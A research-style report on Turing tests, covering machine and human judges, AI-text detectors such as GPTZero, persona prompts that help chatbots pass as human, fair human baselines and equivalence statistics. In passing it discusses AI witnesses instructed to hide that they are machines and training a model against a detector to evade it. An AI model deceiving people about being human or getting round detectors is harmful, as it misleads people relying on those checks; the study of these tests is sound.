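A judge can question a witness live or read a transcript of someone else's conversation with the witness. When a person judges from a transcript, researchers call it a displaced test.

| Judge | Questions the witness live | Reads a finished transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ordinary Turing test | Displaced test |
| Machine | Inverted test, live | Inverted test, from transcripts |

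A reader has plenty of time but can't follow up a suspicious answer.

In a 2024 study, Ishika Rathi and colleagues had people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, read transcripts of earlier two-party games and decide whether each witness was human. Both the people and the models were less accurate than the interrogators who had asked the questions. They also judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the human witnesses.

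That result is now mostly of historical interest because much better machine judges exist. It is also unclear how much readers lose by not asking the questions themselves. Another analysis found no significant loss and suggested that judges' differing ideas of how humans and AI behave may matter more.

### The San Diego conversations as a benchmark

Hager and colleagues built *Inverse Turing Bench* from the longer conversations in the five-minute San Diego games. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used the same 557 pairs in *HAL*, and explain that games were dropped if either conversation had fewer than 50 words, because these were either obvious or uninformative. That removed roughly half of the games.

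Each judge read both conversations from a game and had to pick the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, was right in 89% of the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of the same games.

Older and smaller models did worse. GPT-5.1 scored 68%, GPT-4 48% and GPT-3.5 40%. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 77.9% with maximum reasoning and 77.6% with none.

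The persona prompt had a large effect on both people and language models:

| Judge | AI witness without persona | AI witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 69% | 40% |

The two language models almost always recognised the machine when it had no persona, but did only a little better than guessing when it had one. People usually judged the machine with a persona to be the human. They were right about these witnesses only 40% of the time, so reversing all their verdicts would have made them slightly more accurate than Opus.

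### Why the persona didn't fool GPTZero

GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it. Hager and colleagues describe it as a detector based on token probabilities. Such a program estimates how predictable each word is from the words before it. After "I grew up in San", for example, "Diego" is a likely next word. Language models write by choosing likely next words, so very predictable text suggests a model wrote it.

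The San Diego persona prompt instructed the model to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use some slang, and usually reply in fewer than five words. This changed the witness's apparent character, but the model still generated its words according to their probabilities. Opus and GPT-5.5 had to judge the witness by what it said and how it behaved, which the prompt was meant to disguise.

In the 61 games with ELIZA, GPTZero picked the human only 59% of the time, which is compatible with guessing, while Opus and GPT-5.5 were right every time. ELIZA's scripted replies lack the statistical pattern of text from a language model. Anyone who reads them can see that something is wrong, but GPTZero doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense. Without ELIZA, GPTZero's accuracy would have been between 90% and 93%, depending on whether it read the whole conversation or only the witness's messages.

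Word probabilities alone don't guarantee success. DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also uses them, scored 46%. Hager and colleagues ran it with a language model of only 125 million parameters, which may be why it did so badly. GPTZero's developers have trained it on text from popular language models, which probably explains much of its advantage.

GPTZero was also more accurate when it had two witnesses to compare. It labelled the witness in a single conversation correctly 77% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 89% when Hager and colleagues chose the witness to whom it gave the higher probability of being human. A two-party test doesn't allow this comparison, so GPTZero would make about twice as many mistakes in one.

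GPTZero might also be less reliable on other short texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI writing. GPTZero's results were inconsistent on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that another program had rewritten to seem human. Pangram, a competing detector, largely kept its accuracy on both.

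### Noticing a trait and weighing it

Language models may detect more than their verdicts show. When Hasan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the human in the same 557 pairs, it was right 65% of the time. It was much more accurate on the written answers to the Strange Stories, where the AI authors had no persona.

The researchers then asked GPT-5 for ratings instead of a verdict. It scored each witness from 1 to 5 on 32 traits, such as whether the witness kept replies brief or made small typing errors. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to labelled games to decide how much weight each rating should get. GPT-5's ratings combined with this model gave the right answer 77% of the time, even though each conversation was judged separately. Evidently GPT-5 could rate useful traits but, much like human readers, weighed them badly when it decided for itself.

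Brief, casual replies were the strongest sign that a witness was human, and small typing errors were also a sign. Slang, niche cultural references and natural, idiomatic phrasing all pointed to a machine. An interrogator who took slang as a sign of a human would have made the same mistake as the Finnish interrogators.

Hasan and colleagues warn that these weights aren't a universal measure of how human someone seems. But a shorter version of their score still worked on conversations from an unrelated study of how people talk about cancer. In a random pair of one human and one AI conversation from that study, the human one would score higher about 91% of the time.

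### Judges that are newer than the witnesses

The best language models in the benchmark were newer than the AI witnesses they judged, so their training data may have included text written by GPT-4.5, GPT-4o or LLaMa. It might also have included the transcripts that Jones and Bergen had released. Hager and colleagues accept that exposure to the witnesses' writing may explain part of the result. They leave open whether new models can recognise other new models.

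Familiarity with particular witnesses can help. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small and much older language model, on some of the labelled games and tested it on the rest. It scored 78%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 did without any labelled examples. A program that only counted words scored 47%, so DistilBERT had learned a more complicated pattern than the use of a few favourite words.

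Practice gave machine judges a similar advantage in a much larger study. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) report 72,191 tests in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, the published version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* In these tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges assessed responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in three language tasks and three visual ones.

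In most tests, the judges saw a single response or a finished conversation. People recognised only 47% of AI conversation exchanges and 46% of AI image captions. Simple AI judges outperformed people on most tasks. In word association, where responses are very short, an AI judge recognised 91% of the machine's responses and people 47%, according to Harvard's summary of the research.

These AI judges were mostly simple classifiers trained on labelled human and AI responses, while the human judges had no training. In a separate experiment, people received feedback, and the researchers retrained a classifier on only as many examples as the people had seen. People then did better than the classifier at recognising AI in a colour-estimation task, but the classifier still did better in two other visual tasks. So part of the classifiers' usual advantage comes from training on more examples.

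Zhang and colleagues also ran their live test with a newer witness, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled. Judges had made no mistakes when they questioned GPT-3.5, but they were not always right about the newer model, even though they could question it too.

### People and models in the same chat

A fairer comparison between human and machine judges gives both the same job under the same conditions. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, tried this with 17 people and 19 language models. They chatted in groups of four for three minutes, without being told how many of the others were human. Each then named the participants they thought were people.

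People scored 72% and the models 47%. The models' main mistake was to take too many of the other machines for people.

The scores are hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues put chance at 12.5%, because an answer counted as correct only if it was right about all three of the other participants. They also report that human interrogators identified 66% of the humans, and that half of the participants they judged to be human were machines. These figures fit better if each participant was scored separately and about 28% of them were human. Guessing at random would then score 50%, and calling every participant a machine would score 72%, the same as the human interrogators scored.

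On that reading, people would still have shown some skill, since they named 66% of the humans but only about 25% of the machines. They also had easy clues, because human messages averaged 5.3 words, while the machines' messages were more than three times as long and contained about half as many spelling mistakes. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a leading model would judge.

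### Seven chatbots and three catches

In October 2026, the news article *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that seven chatbots had identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. Researchers at Paris Cité University published the original study in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*.

In the test that Müller (2026) describes in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* ("AI fails the inverted Turing test"), a chatbot could ask one hidden witness up to ten questions. The chatbot then decided whether the witness was human or AI, gave a probability and explained its reasons. The human witnesses were 20 members of the research group.

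The same seven chatbots also served as AI witnesses, with one of two prompts. The short one told them only to hide that they were AI and to communicate as much like a human as possible. The long one also specified a consistent personality, short and varied answers, and occasional small mistakes. The judges caught 6.1% of the witnesses given the short prompt and none of those given the long one.

Müller's total of 238 tests is consistent with Agarwal's 98 if each of the seven judges questioned all 20 people, making 140 tests, and all seven chatbots under both prompts, making 98. The reported 6.1% would then be three catches in the 49 tests with the short prompt.

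These chatbots failed where Opus and GPT-5.5 succeeded, but they had a different task. The benchmark's judges were told that exactly one of two witnesses was human. These chatbots judged one witness at a time, so they could answer "human" every time, and they nearly always did when the witness was a machine. On average, they gave AI witnesses an 88% probability of being human and real people only 78%.

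A forced choice between two witnesses would not have made the machine interrogators reliable. They judged AI witnesses to be human in 95 of 98 tests, or 97%. Even if they had judged every real person human, their accuracy on pairs of witnesses would have been at most about 52%, by the formula in the first section of this report. To do better, they would have had to compare the two witnesses in more detail, but on average they gave AI witnesses a higher probability of being human than they gave real people.

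The judges were also older models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and they judged models of the same generation. Every AI witness was instructed to hide that it was an AI, whereas about half of those in the benchmark had no persona. The study also had no equivalent of GPTZero, which did best in the benchmark.

Finally, the chatbots had to choose their own questions and chose poorly, asking most often about feelings (14% of questions) and memories (13%). They justified their verdicts mainly by how authentic the witness's personality or how believable its emotions seemed, both of which a language model can imitate. When they did catch a machine, the main clue was that its answers were noticeably structured and uniform. Müller adds that what the witnesses said was hardly a reliable guide to whether they were human.

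The study is good evidence that chatbots from 2025 made poor interrogators, but it doesn't show that newer models would too. The benchmark can't settle this either, because its judges never asked questions. Hager and colleagues suggest live inverted tests as future work.

### Whether machine assistance would change the result

Interrogators with access to GPTZero would probably have reversed the San Diego result, at least in the longer conversations. If they had pasted both conversations into the detector and followed its scores, they would have picked the real person in about nine games out of ten. This would have taken no special skill in questioning, and they could have overruled the detector when a witness like ELIZA wrote nonsense.

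The same approach should give interrogators a considerable advantage in a longer test, since a two-hour interview would give a detector far more text. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because longer conversations in the benchmark were not consistently easier to judge and there were few examples at the longest lengths. Across lengths, GPTZero's accuracy ranged from 79% to 100% and Opus's from 59% to 86%.

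A well-prepared opponent could also train a model against the detector. Hasan and colleagues did this with their own score, rewarding language models for conversations that scored as more human. The scores rose for models of every size they tried, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. People also perceived a model trained this way as human-like more often in side-by-side chats. Hasan and colleagues didn't train against GPTZero, but anyone entering a model in a serious test could try to, since GPTZero is sold to the public.

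Organisers could respond by choosing the detector after entries had closed, or by using several and keeping their names secret. They would also have to measure how often each one misclassifies a person as a machine. In a two-party test, a detector that flagged every casual writer would flag the model but also many of the human witnesses.

Machines could also help with the questions. *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (French, 2000) describes an interrogator who surveys the public before the test. The survey asks, for instance, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as a name for a computer company, or for air-filled bags worn on the feet to cross swamps. The interrogator then asks the witnesses the same questions and compares their answers with the survey. The questions are meant to reveal unconscious associations that come from human experience.

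A language model could write hundreds of such questions and compare the answers within seconds. But the witness might be just as good at predicting typical answers, and a real person might give unusual ones. None of the experiments with machine judges tested this kind of help.

Even if the rules bar such assistance, as those of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager seem to, organisers could still learn what difference it would have made by collecting the interrogators' verdicts before running detectors on the transcripts. A model might fool all the human interrogators but not a detector given the same conversations. The San Diego evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 with its persona would have done this in most of its longer games.

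## What a fair human baseline requires

A human baseline is how often interrogators judge real people to be human when those people are tested under the same conditions as the machine. *Human or Not?*, by Jannai, Meron and colleagues at AI21 Labs (2023), describes the largest experiment to measure one. It was an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month.

Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each bot had a persona and a typing delay, and some left the chat if the other player was offensive.

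Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They recognised bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time, so they took 27% of real people for bots. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% as not much higher than chance, but players judged only 40% of bots to be human, compared with 73% of people. By the formula in the first section, those bots would win only about a third of three-party games.

The overall 68% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. The three percentages are consistent only if roughly four in ten partners were bots, so someone who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time.

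Many players posed as bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in people's messages. Partners still recognised 75% of these players as human, slightly more than average. The people whom partners most often mistook for bots commonly reused replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

Recognition varied more with manners. Partners identified as human 87% of players who used rude or vulgar language, but only 69% of those who were very polite. Rude players may have differed in other ways too. But if the same bots faced each group in three-party games, the formula gives the bots a win rate of 35% against the polite players and 27% against the rude ones.

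The choice of baseline can also decide whether a machine passes. In the 2024 two-party experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 54%, with an uncertainty of 44% to 63%. They counted this as a pass because it was not significantly different from 50%. But it was significantly below the 67% that people scored, so GPT-4 failed by the human baseline.

### People whom interrogators took for machines

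In 2012 Kevin Warwick, who helped to organise several Turing tests, served as a hidden human in a test at Bletchley Park. Warwick and Shah report in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that none of his six interrogators judged him to be human. One seemed not to recognise his references to *The Good Life*, an old British television comedy, and was certain that he was a machine.

Another person at the event claimed not to have a name and denied ever having been to Bletchley Park, where the event was being held. The interrogator judged this person to be a machine, which seems reasonable. *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, which analyses transcripts from the same day, calls this kind of mistake the confederate effect.

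The organisers told the hidden humans to be themselves without revealing who they were, and gave them no payment or other incentive. "Be yourself" is poor advice for someone trying to prove that they are human. Hill argues that a witness who tells the truth in a detached way contributes little, and that one who takes the job seriously has to work out how to thwart the machine. Hill suggests that letting the witness read and criticise the machine's replies might help.

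### Conditions that favour the machine

Bored or unpaid human witnesses make the machine look better. Jones and Bergen offered no incentives in their 2023 public experiment, and some human witnesses pretended to be AIs. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the human score and raised the machine's. Some interrogators took the pretense as a sign that the witness was human, which probably reduced the effect.

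Online experimenters also can't see what else a witness is doing. Temtsin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a phone call during a game, which makes the comparison with the machine unfair. But even under supervision in their laboratory, participants misunderstood their roles in 8 of 84 games.

One way to motivate human witnesses is to let them look for each other. In *The Turing Game*, Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which two people try to identify each other while one chatbot tries to blend in. This gives each person a reason to ask good questions and give convincing answers.

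Coaching is a less obvious advantage. In San Diego, the best machines had a persona prompt, while the people had only the instructions for the game. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They defend prompting by arguing that every program needs instructions, which justifies coaching the machine but doesn't justify withholding coaching from the people.

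Telling human witnesses what makes interrogators suspicious and letting them practise would be better than giving everyone the same persona. A shared persona is a poor solution because a 50-year-old playing a teenager is also pretending to be someone else. *Human or Not?* suggests that coaching could help. In that study, 85% of people who made requests that an AI would normally refuse were recognised as human, compared with 73% of people in general.

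Jones and Bergen also chose the persona and models based on earlier success, but they did not select human witnesses for how convincing they were. Choosing the most convincing people might have given the models much stronger opponents.

A model with a casual persona gains a further advantage when interrogators have an outdated picture of machines. Players commented on spelling in about 26,000 *Human or Not?* conversations with bots, and they recognised the bot in only 55% of them. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players had noticed a mistake and concluded that only a person would make it. Players recognised bots that used vulgar language even less often, 52% of the time.

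The same assumptions make interrogators more likely to mistake people who write carefully or politely for chatbots. Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. An experimenter who wants to know whether the public can spot a chatbot should leave the interrogators' misconceptions alone, but one who wants to know whether anybody can spot it should correct them first.

### The machine has to lie

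One disadvantage for the machine is that it has to invent a life, while human witnesses can describe their own. Turing's game might remedy this, since on one reading a man and a machine both pretend to be women, so both have to lie. But Jones and Bergen point out that interrogators then wouldn't know that a witness might not be human, which might make the test less adversarial.

Lying may be less of a handicap than it seems, at least in a short conversation. In the man-woman games at Canterbury, men pretending to be women won 21 of 37 games against real women. The sample is small, and pretending to be a woman is easier than inventing a whole life, but lying did not obviously hurt the men's chances.

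A test of whether a machine can hide from interrogators needs no correction for lying, because lying is part of the task. But a comparison of the machine's skill with a person's should use a person who also has to lie. Wellyanto and colleagues include such a person in their imitation game, where a human friend of the target competes with the machine to impersonate him. They acknowledge that their 10 and 20 rounds could reveal only large differences. In an ordinary Turing test, some human witnesses could play with an invented name, job and childhood, as the Kurzweil–Kapor wager already allows.

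### Differences in age, dialect and speed

A mismatch between the witnesses can favour either side. A human witness is at a disadvantage when their background differs from the interrogator's. Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* reproduces a conversation from the 2008 Loebner Prize between an English interrogator and an international student. The student kept returning questions instead of answering them, and repeated back a question about a favourite film. The interrogator decided that the student was a machine.

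In another of the 2008 games, a woman said she didn't know who Sarah Palin was, less than a month before the election in which Palin was running for US vice-president. The interrogator asked the woman what she had been doing for the last two months and judged her to be a machine. He judged the other witness, the chatbot Eugene Goostman, to be human without ever asking it about Palin.

The machine is at a disadvantage if the human witness and the interrogator share local knowledge that the machine's prompt leaves out. Experimenters can reduce this disadvantage by matching the machine's character to the participants. In their 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned each machine an American city and languages common there. They chose the city partly by how much of their website's earlier traffic had come from it.

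Timing can reveal a machine before anyone has typed a word, since a program is always available and a person may not be. In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen therefore made players wait for a machine about as long as recent players had waited for a person. But people sometimes met one machine after another because nobody else was online. Some said this led them to expect a machine, so Jones and Bergen discarded the games in which the interrogator's last three opponents had all been machines (2,104 of 6,845). Such an expectation lowers the scores of both human and machine witnesses in a two-party test. It matters less in a three-party test, where the interrogator must choose one witness as the human.

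### What a win rate above 50% means

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in San Diego means that it could be distinguished from the people it played against, because someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen explain how a machine can seem more human than a real person. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how humans and machines behave. A machine can match an interrogator's idea of a human better than a real person does, especially if the person is reserved or formal.

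They still call this a pass because people also differ in how human they seem. On this view, a machine succeeds if it seems more human than most people, just as it might write better poems than most people. Warwick's six "not human" verdicts are some evidence that people differ, though six verdicts can't show by how much.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different comparisons. A randomly chosen person would win 50% of games against other people on average, so a machine that wins 73% isn't like a randomly chosen person, though it may be like an unusually convincing one. To find out, an experimenter needs to know how common such people are.

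### Games between two people

Games with two human witnesses would provide a fair baseline. The interrogator questions both and chooses the one who seems more human. One witness wins each game, so the average win rate has to be 50%. The useful figure is how much individual witnesses' win rates vary around that average.

Suppose 40 people each play 20 games as witnesses, which makes 400 games in total. Even if everyone were equally convincing, luck would make their win rates vary, with a standard deviation of about 11.2 percentage points. The real variation can be estimated by subtracting the effect of luck:

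real variation = √(observed variation² − 11.2²)

Two invented results lead to opposite conclusions:

| Observed standard deviation | Real standard deviation | Distance of 73% from the average | People who would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 15 points | 1.5 standard deviations | About 7% |
| 12 points | 4 points | More than 5 standard deviations | Practically nobody |

The first result would support Jones and Bergen. GPT-4.5 would resemble the most convincing person in a group of about 15, and a search for good human witnesses could find someone equally convincing. With that much variation, the best of 20 people should win about 78% of games against people in general. The second result would mean that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than real people ever do, and its success would be a clue that it was a machine.

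The San Diego experiments can't settle this, because each human witness played only about four games, all against machines. The 2008 Loebner Prize included 24 pairs of humans among its 96 tests, though the organisers didn't explicitly tell the interrogators about them. Shah and Warwick used these pairs mainly to study whether interrogators could tell men from women, and found that the interrogators got at least one person's sex wrong in half of them. Even if Shah and Warwick had analysed how human each person seemed, 24 games would be far too few to measure the variation.

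### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Under the usual rule, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is seriously flawed because a machine can pass more easily when fewer games are played. If interrogators caught the machine in eight of ten games, it would still pass, because that result is not significantly better than guessing.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with the same problem in comparing AI models, points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. For a win rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points with 150 games, the number GPT-5 played in San Diego, and about ±16 points with 36 games, as in the Finnish test. A machine with a true win rate of only 40% would pass a 36-game test about three times in four.

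Jones and Bergen's check with ELIZA guards against this only in part. ELIZA won 23% of its games, so catching it shows that the experiment could detect a gap of 27 points, but not that it could detect a gap of five. In their 2023 paper, they mention the stricter alternative of requiring the machine to do significantly better than chance or than people. This avoids the statistical problem, but a perfect imitation would almost always fail.

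An equivalence test addresses the problem. The experimenter chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and then has to show that the true win rate lies between 45% and 55%. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a win rate below 45% and the other to rule out one above 55%. The machine passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its win rate falls within that range.

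The number of games needed is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

In the sample-size formula, 1.645 limits the risk of a false pass to 5%, 1.282 gives a perfect imitation an 80% chance of passing, and 0.25 is the variance of a single game with even odds. With a margin of 0.05, the test requires about 860 games.

| Margin around 50% | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,380 |
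| 5 points | 860 |
| 10 points | 215 |
| 15 points | 95 |

These figures assume that every game is independent. If each interrogator plays four games and their verdicts are slightly correlated (0.1), the number of games needed rises from 860 to about 1,110. If the experimenter has to measure the benchmark, as with Turing's man-woman game, showing that the two error rates are within 5 points of each other would take about 1,700 games of each kind.

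*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) already uses an equivalence test in a "Statistical Turing Test" based on labelling data instead of conversation. The researchers took a group of human labellers, replaced each person in turn with a language model, and checked whether the group still agreed to the same extent. The model passed on film ratings but failed on a dataset from the fact-checking website PolitiFact.

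GPT-4.5 would fail an equivalence test because it wins too often. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which also concerns data labelling, describes the same situation with a model that outperforms human labellers. An equivalence test may correctly reject that model because it differs from them. A non-inferiority test, which requires only that the model be at least nearly as good as people, should accept it. A Turing test should use equivalence to support the claim that a machine is indistinguishable from people, and non-inferiority to support the claim that it is at least as convincing.

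The table applies both standards, with a 10-point margin, to results that pass by the usual rule. It treats the games as independent and splits the undecided Finnish verdicts evenly.

| Machine and interrogators | Win rate | 90% interval | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, both groups | 73% | 68–77% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, Prolific | 65% | 58–71% | Yes | No |
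| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 59% | 53–66% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, 15 minutes | 56% | 49–62% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, undergraduates | 45% | 37–53% | No | No |
| LLaMa without persona, Prolific | 47% | 37–57% | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific | 42% | 33–51% | No | No |
| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish | 49% | 35–62% | No | No |

None of these results shows that a machine was indistinguishable from people, even with a generous margin. But the first four are good evidence that those interrogators couldn't pick out the human. In the 15-minute games with LLaMa, for example, the interval suggests that interrogators' true accuracy was at most about 51%. The last four are inconclusive, and more games could make them clear passes or failures.

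### A protocol for the human baseline

A three-party test that followed these rules would avoid most of the problems:

1. Recruit human witnesses and interrogators from the same population, with similar ages and the same first language. Give the machine a persona that fits this group and the local knowledge its members share.
2. Pay the interrogator and the human witness for each correct verdict. Have them play in supervised rooms, and check beforehand that they understand their roles.
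3. Tell human witnesses what makes people seem like machines, and let them practise with feedback. If the machine's persona is the best of several, hold trial games to find the most convincing people too, and report their results separately from everyone else's.
4. Ask some of the human witnesses to play with an invented identity. Comparing their results with those of the honest witnesses would show how much of a handicap lying is.
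5. Hold back the replies from both witnesses and show them together, so that neither typing speed nor waiting time identifies the machine.
6. Train interrogators on current models, with the right answer after each game, until they stop improving.
7. Mix in about 400 games between two people, and a smaller number with a weak program such as ELIZA. Tell interrogators in advance that some pairs are both human, and ask them in every game which witness seems more human.
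8. Choose the margin, the number of games and the standard (equivalence or non-inferiority) before the first game. Publish the results for each witness as well as the average.

The seventh rule makes the game slightly less like Turing's, because interrogators can no longer be sure that one witness is a machine. But the alternative is to mislead them, and expert interrogators who found out might stop trusting the instructions.

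With a 5-point margin, the protocol would require about 1,260 games, not counting those with the weak program. These would take 315 hours of questioning at 15 minutes each, which a well-funded laboratory could manage, but 2,520 hours at two hours each. An organiser of long games could accept a 10-point margin, which would reduce the games against the machine from 860 to 215.

Much smaller tests can still be useful if the interrogators succeed. For example, a three-trial session of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager produces nine human-or-machine verdicts on the computer. If all nine were correct, that would be strong evidence that the interrogators can identify the machine. If they did no better than chance, the margin of error would be about ±33 points, so the session could not establish that the computer was indistinguishable from a person.
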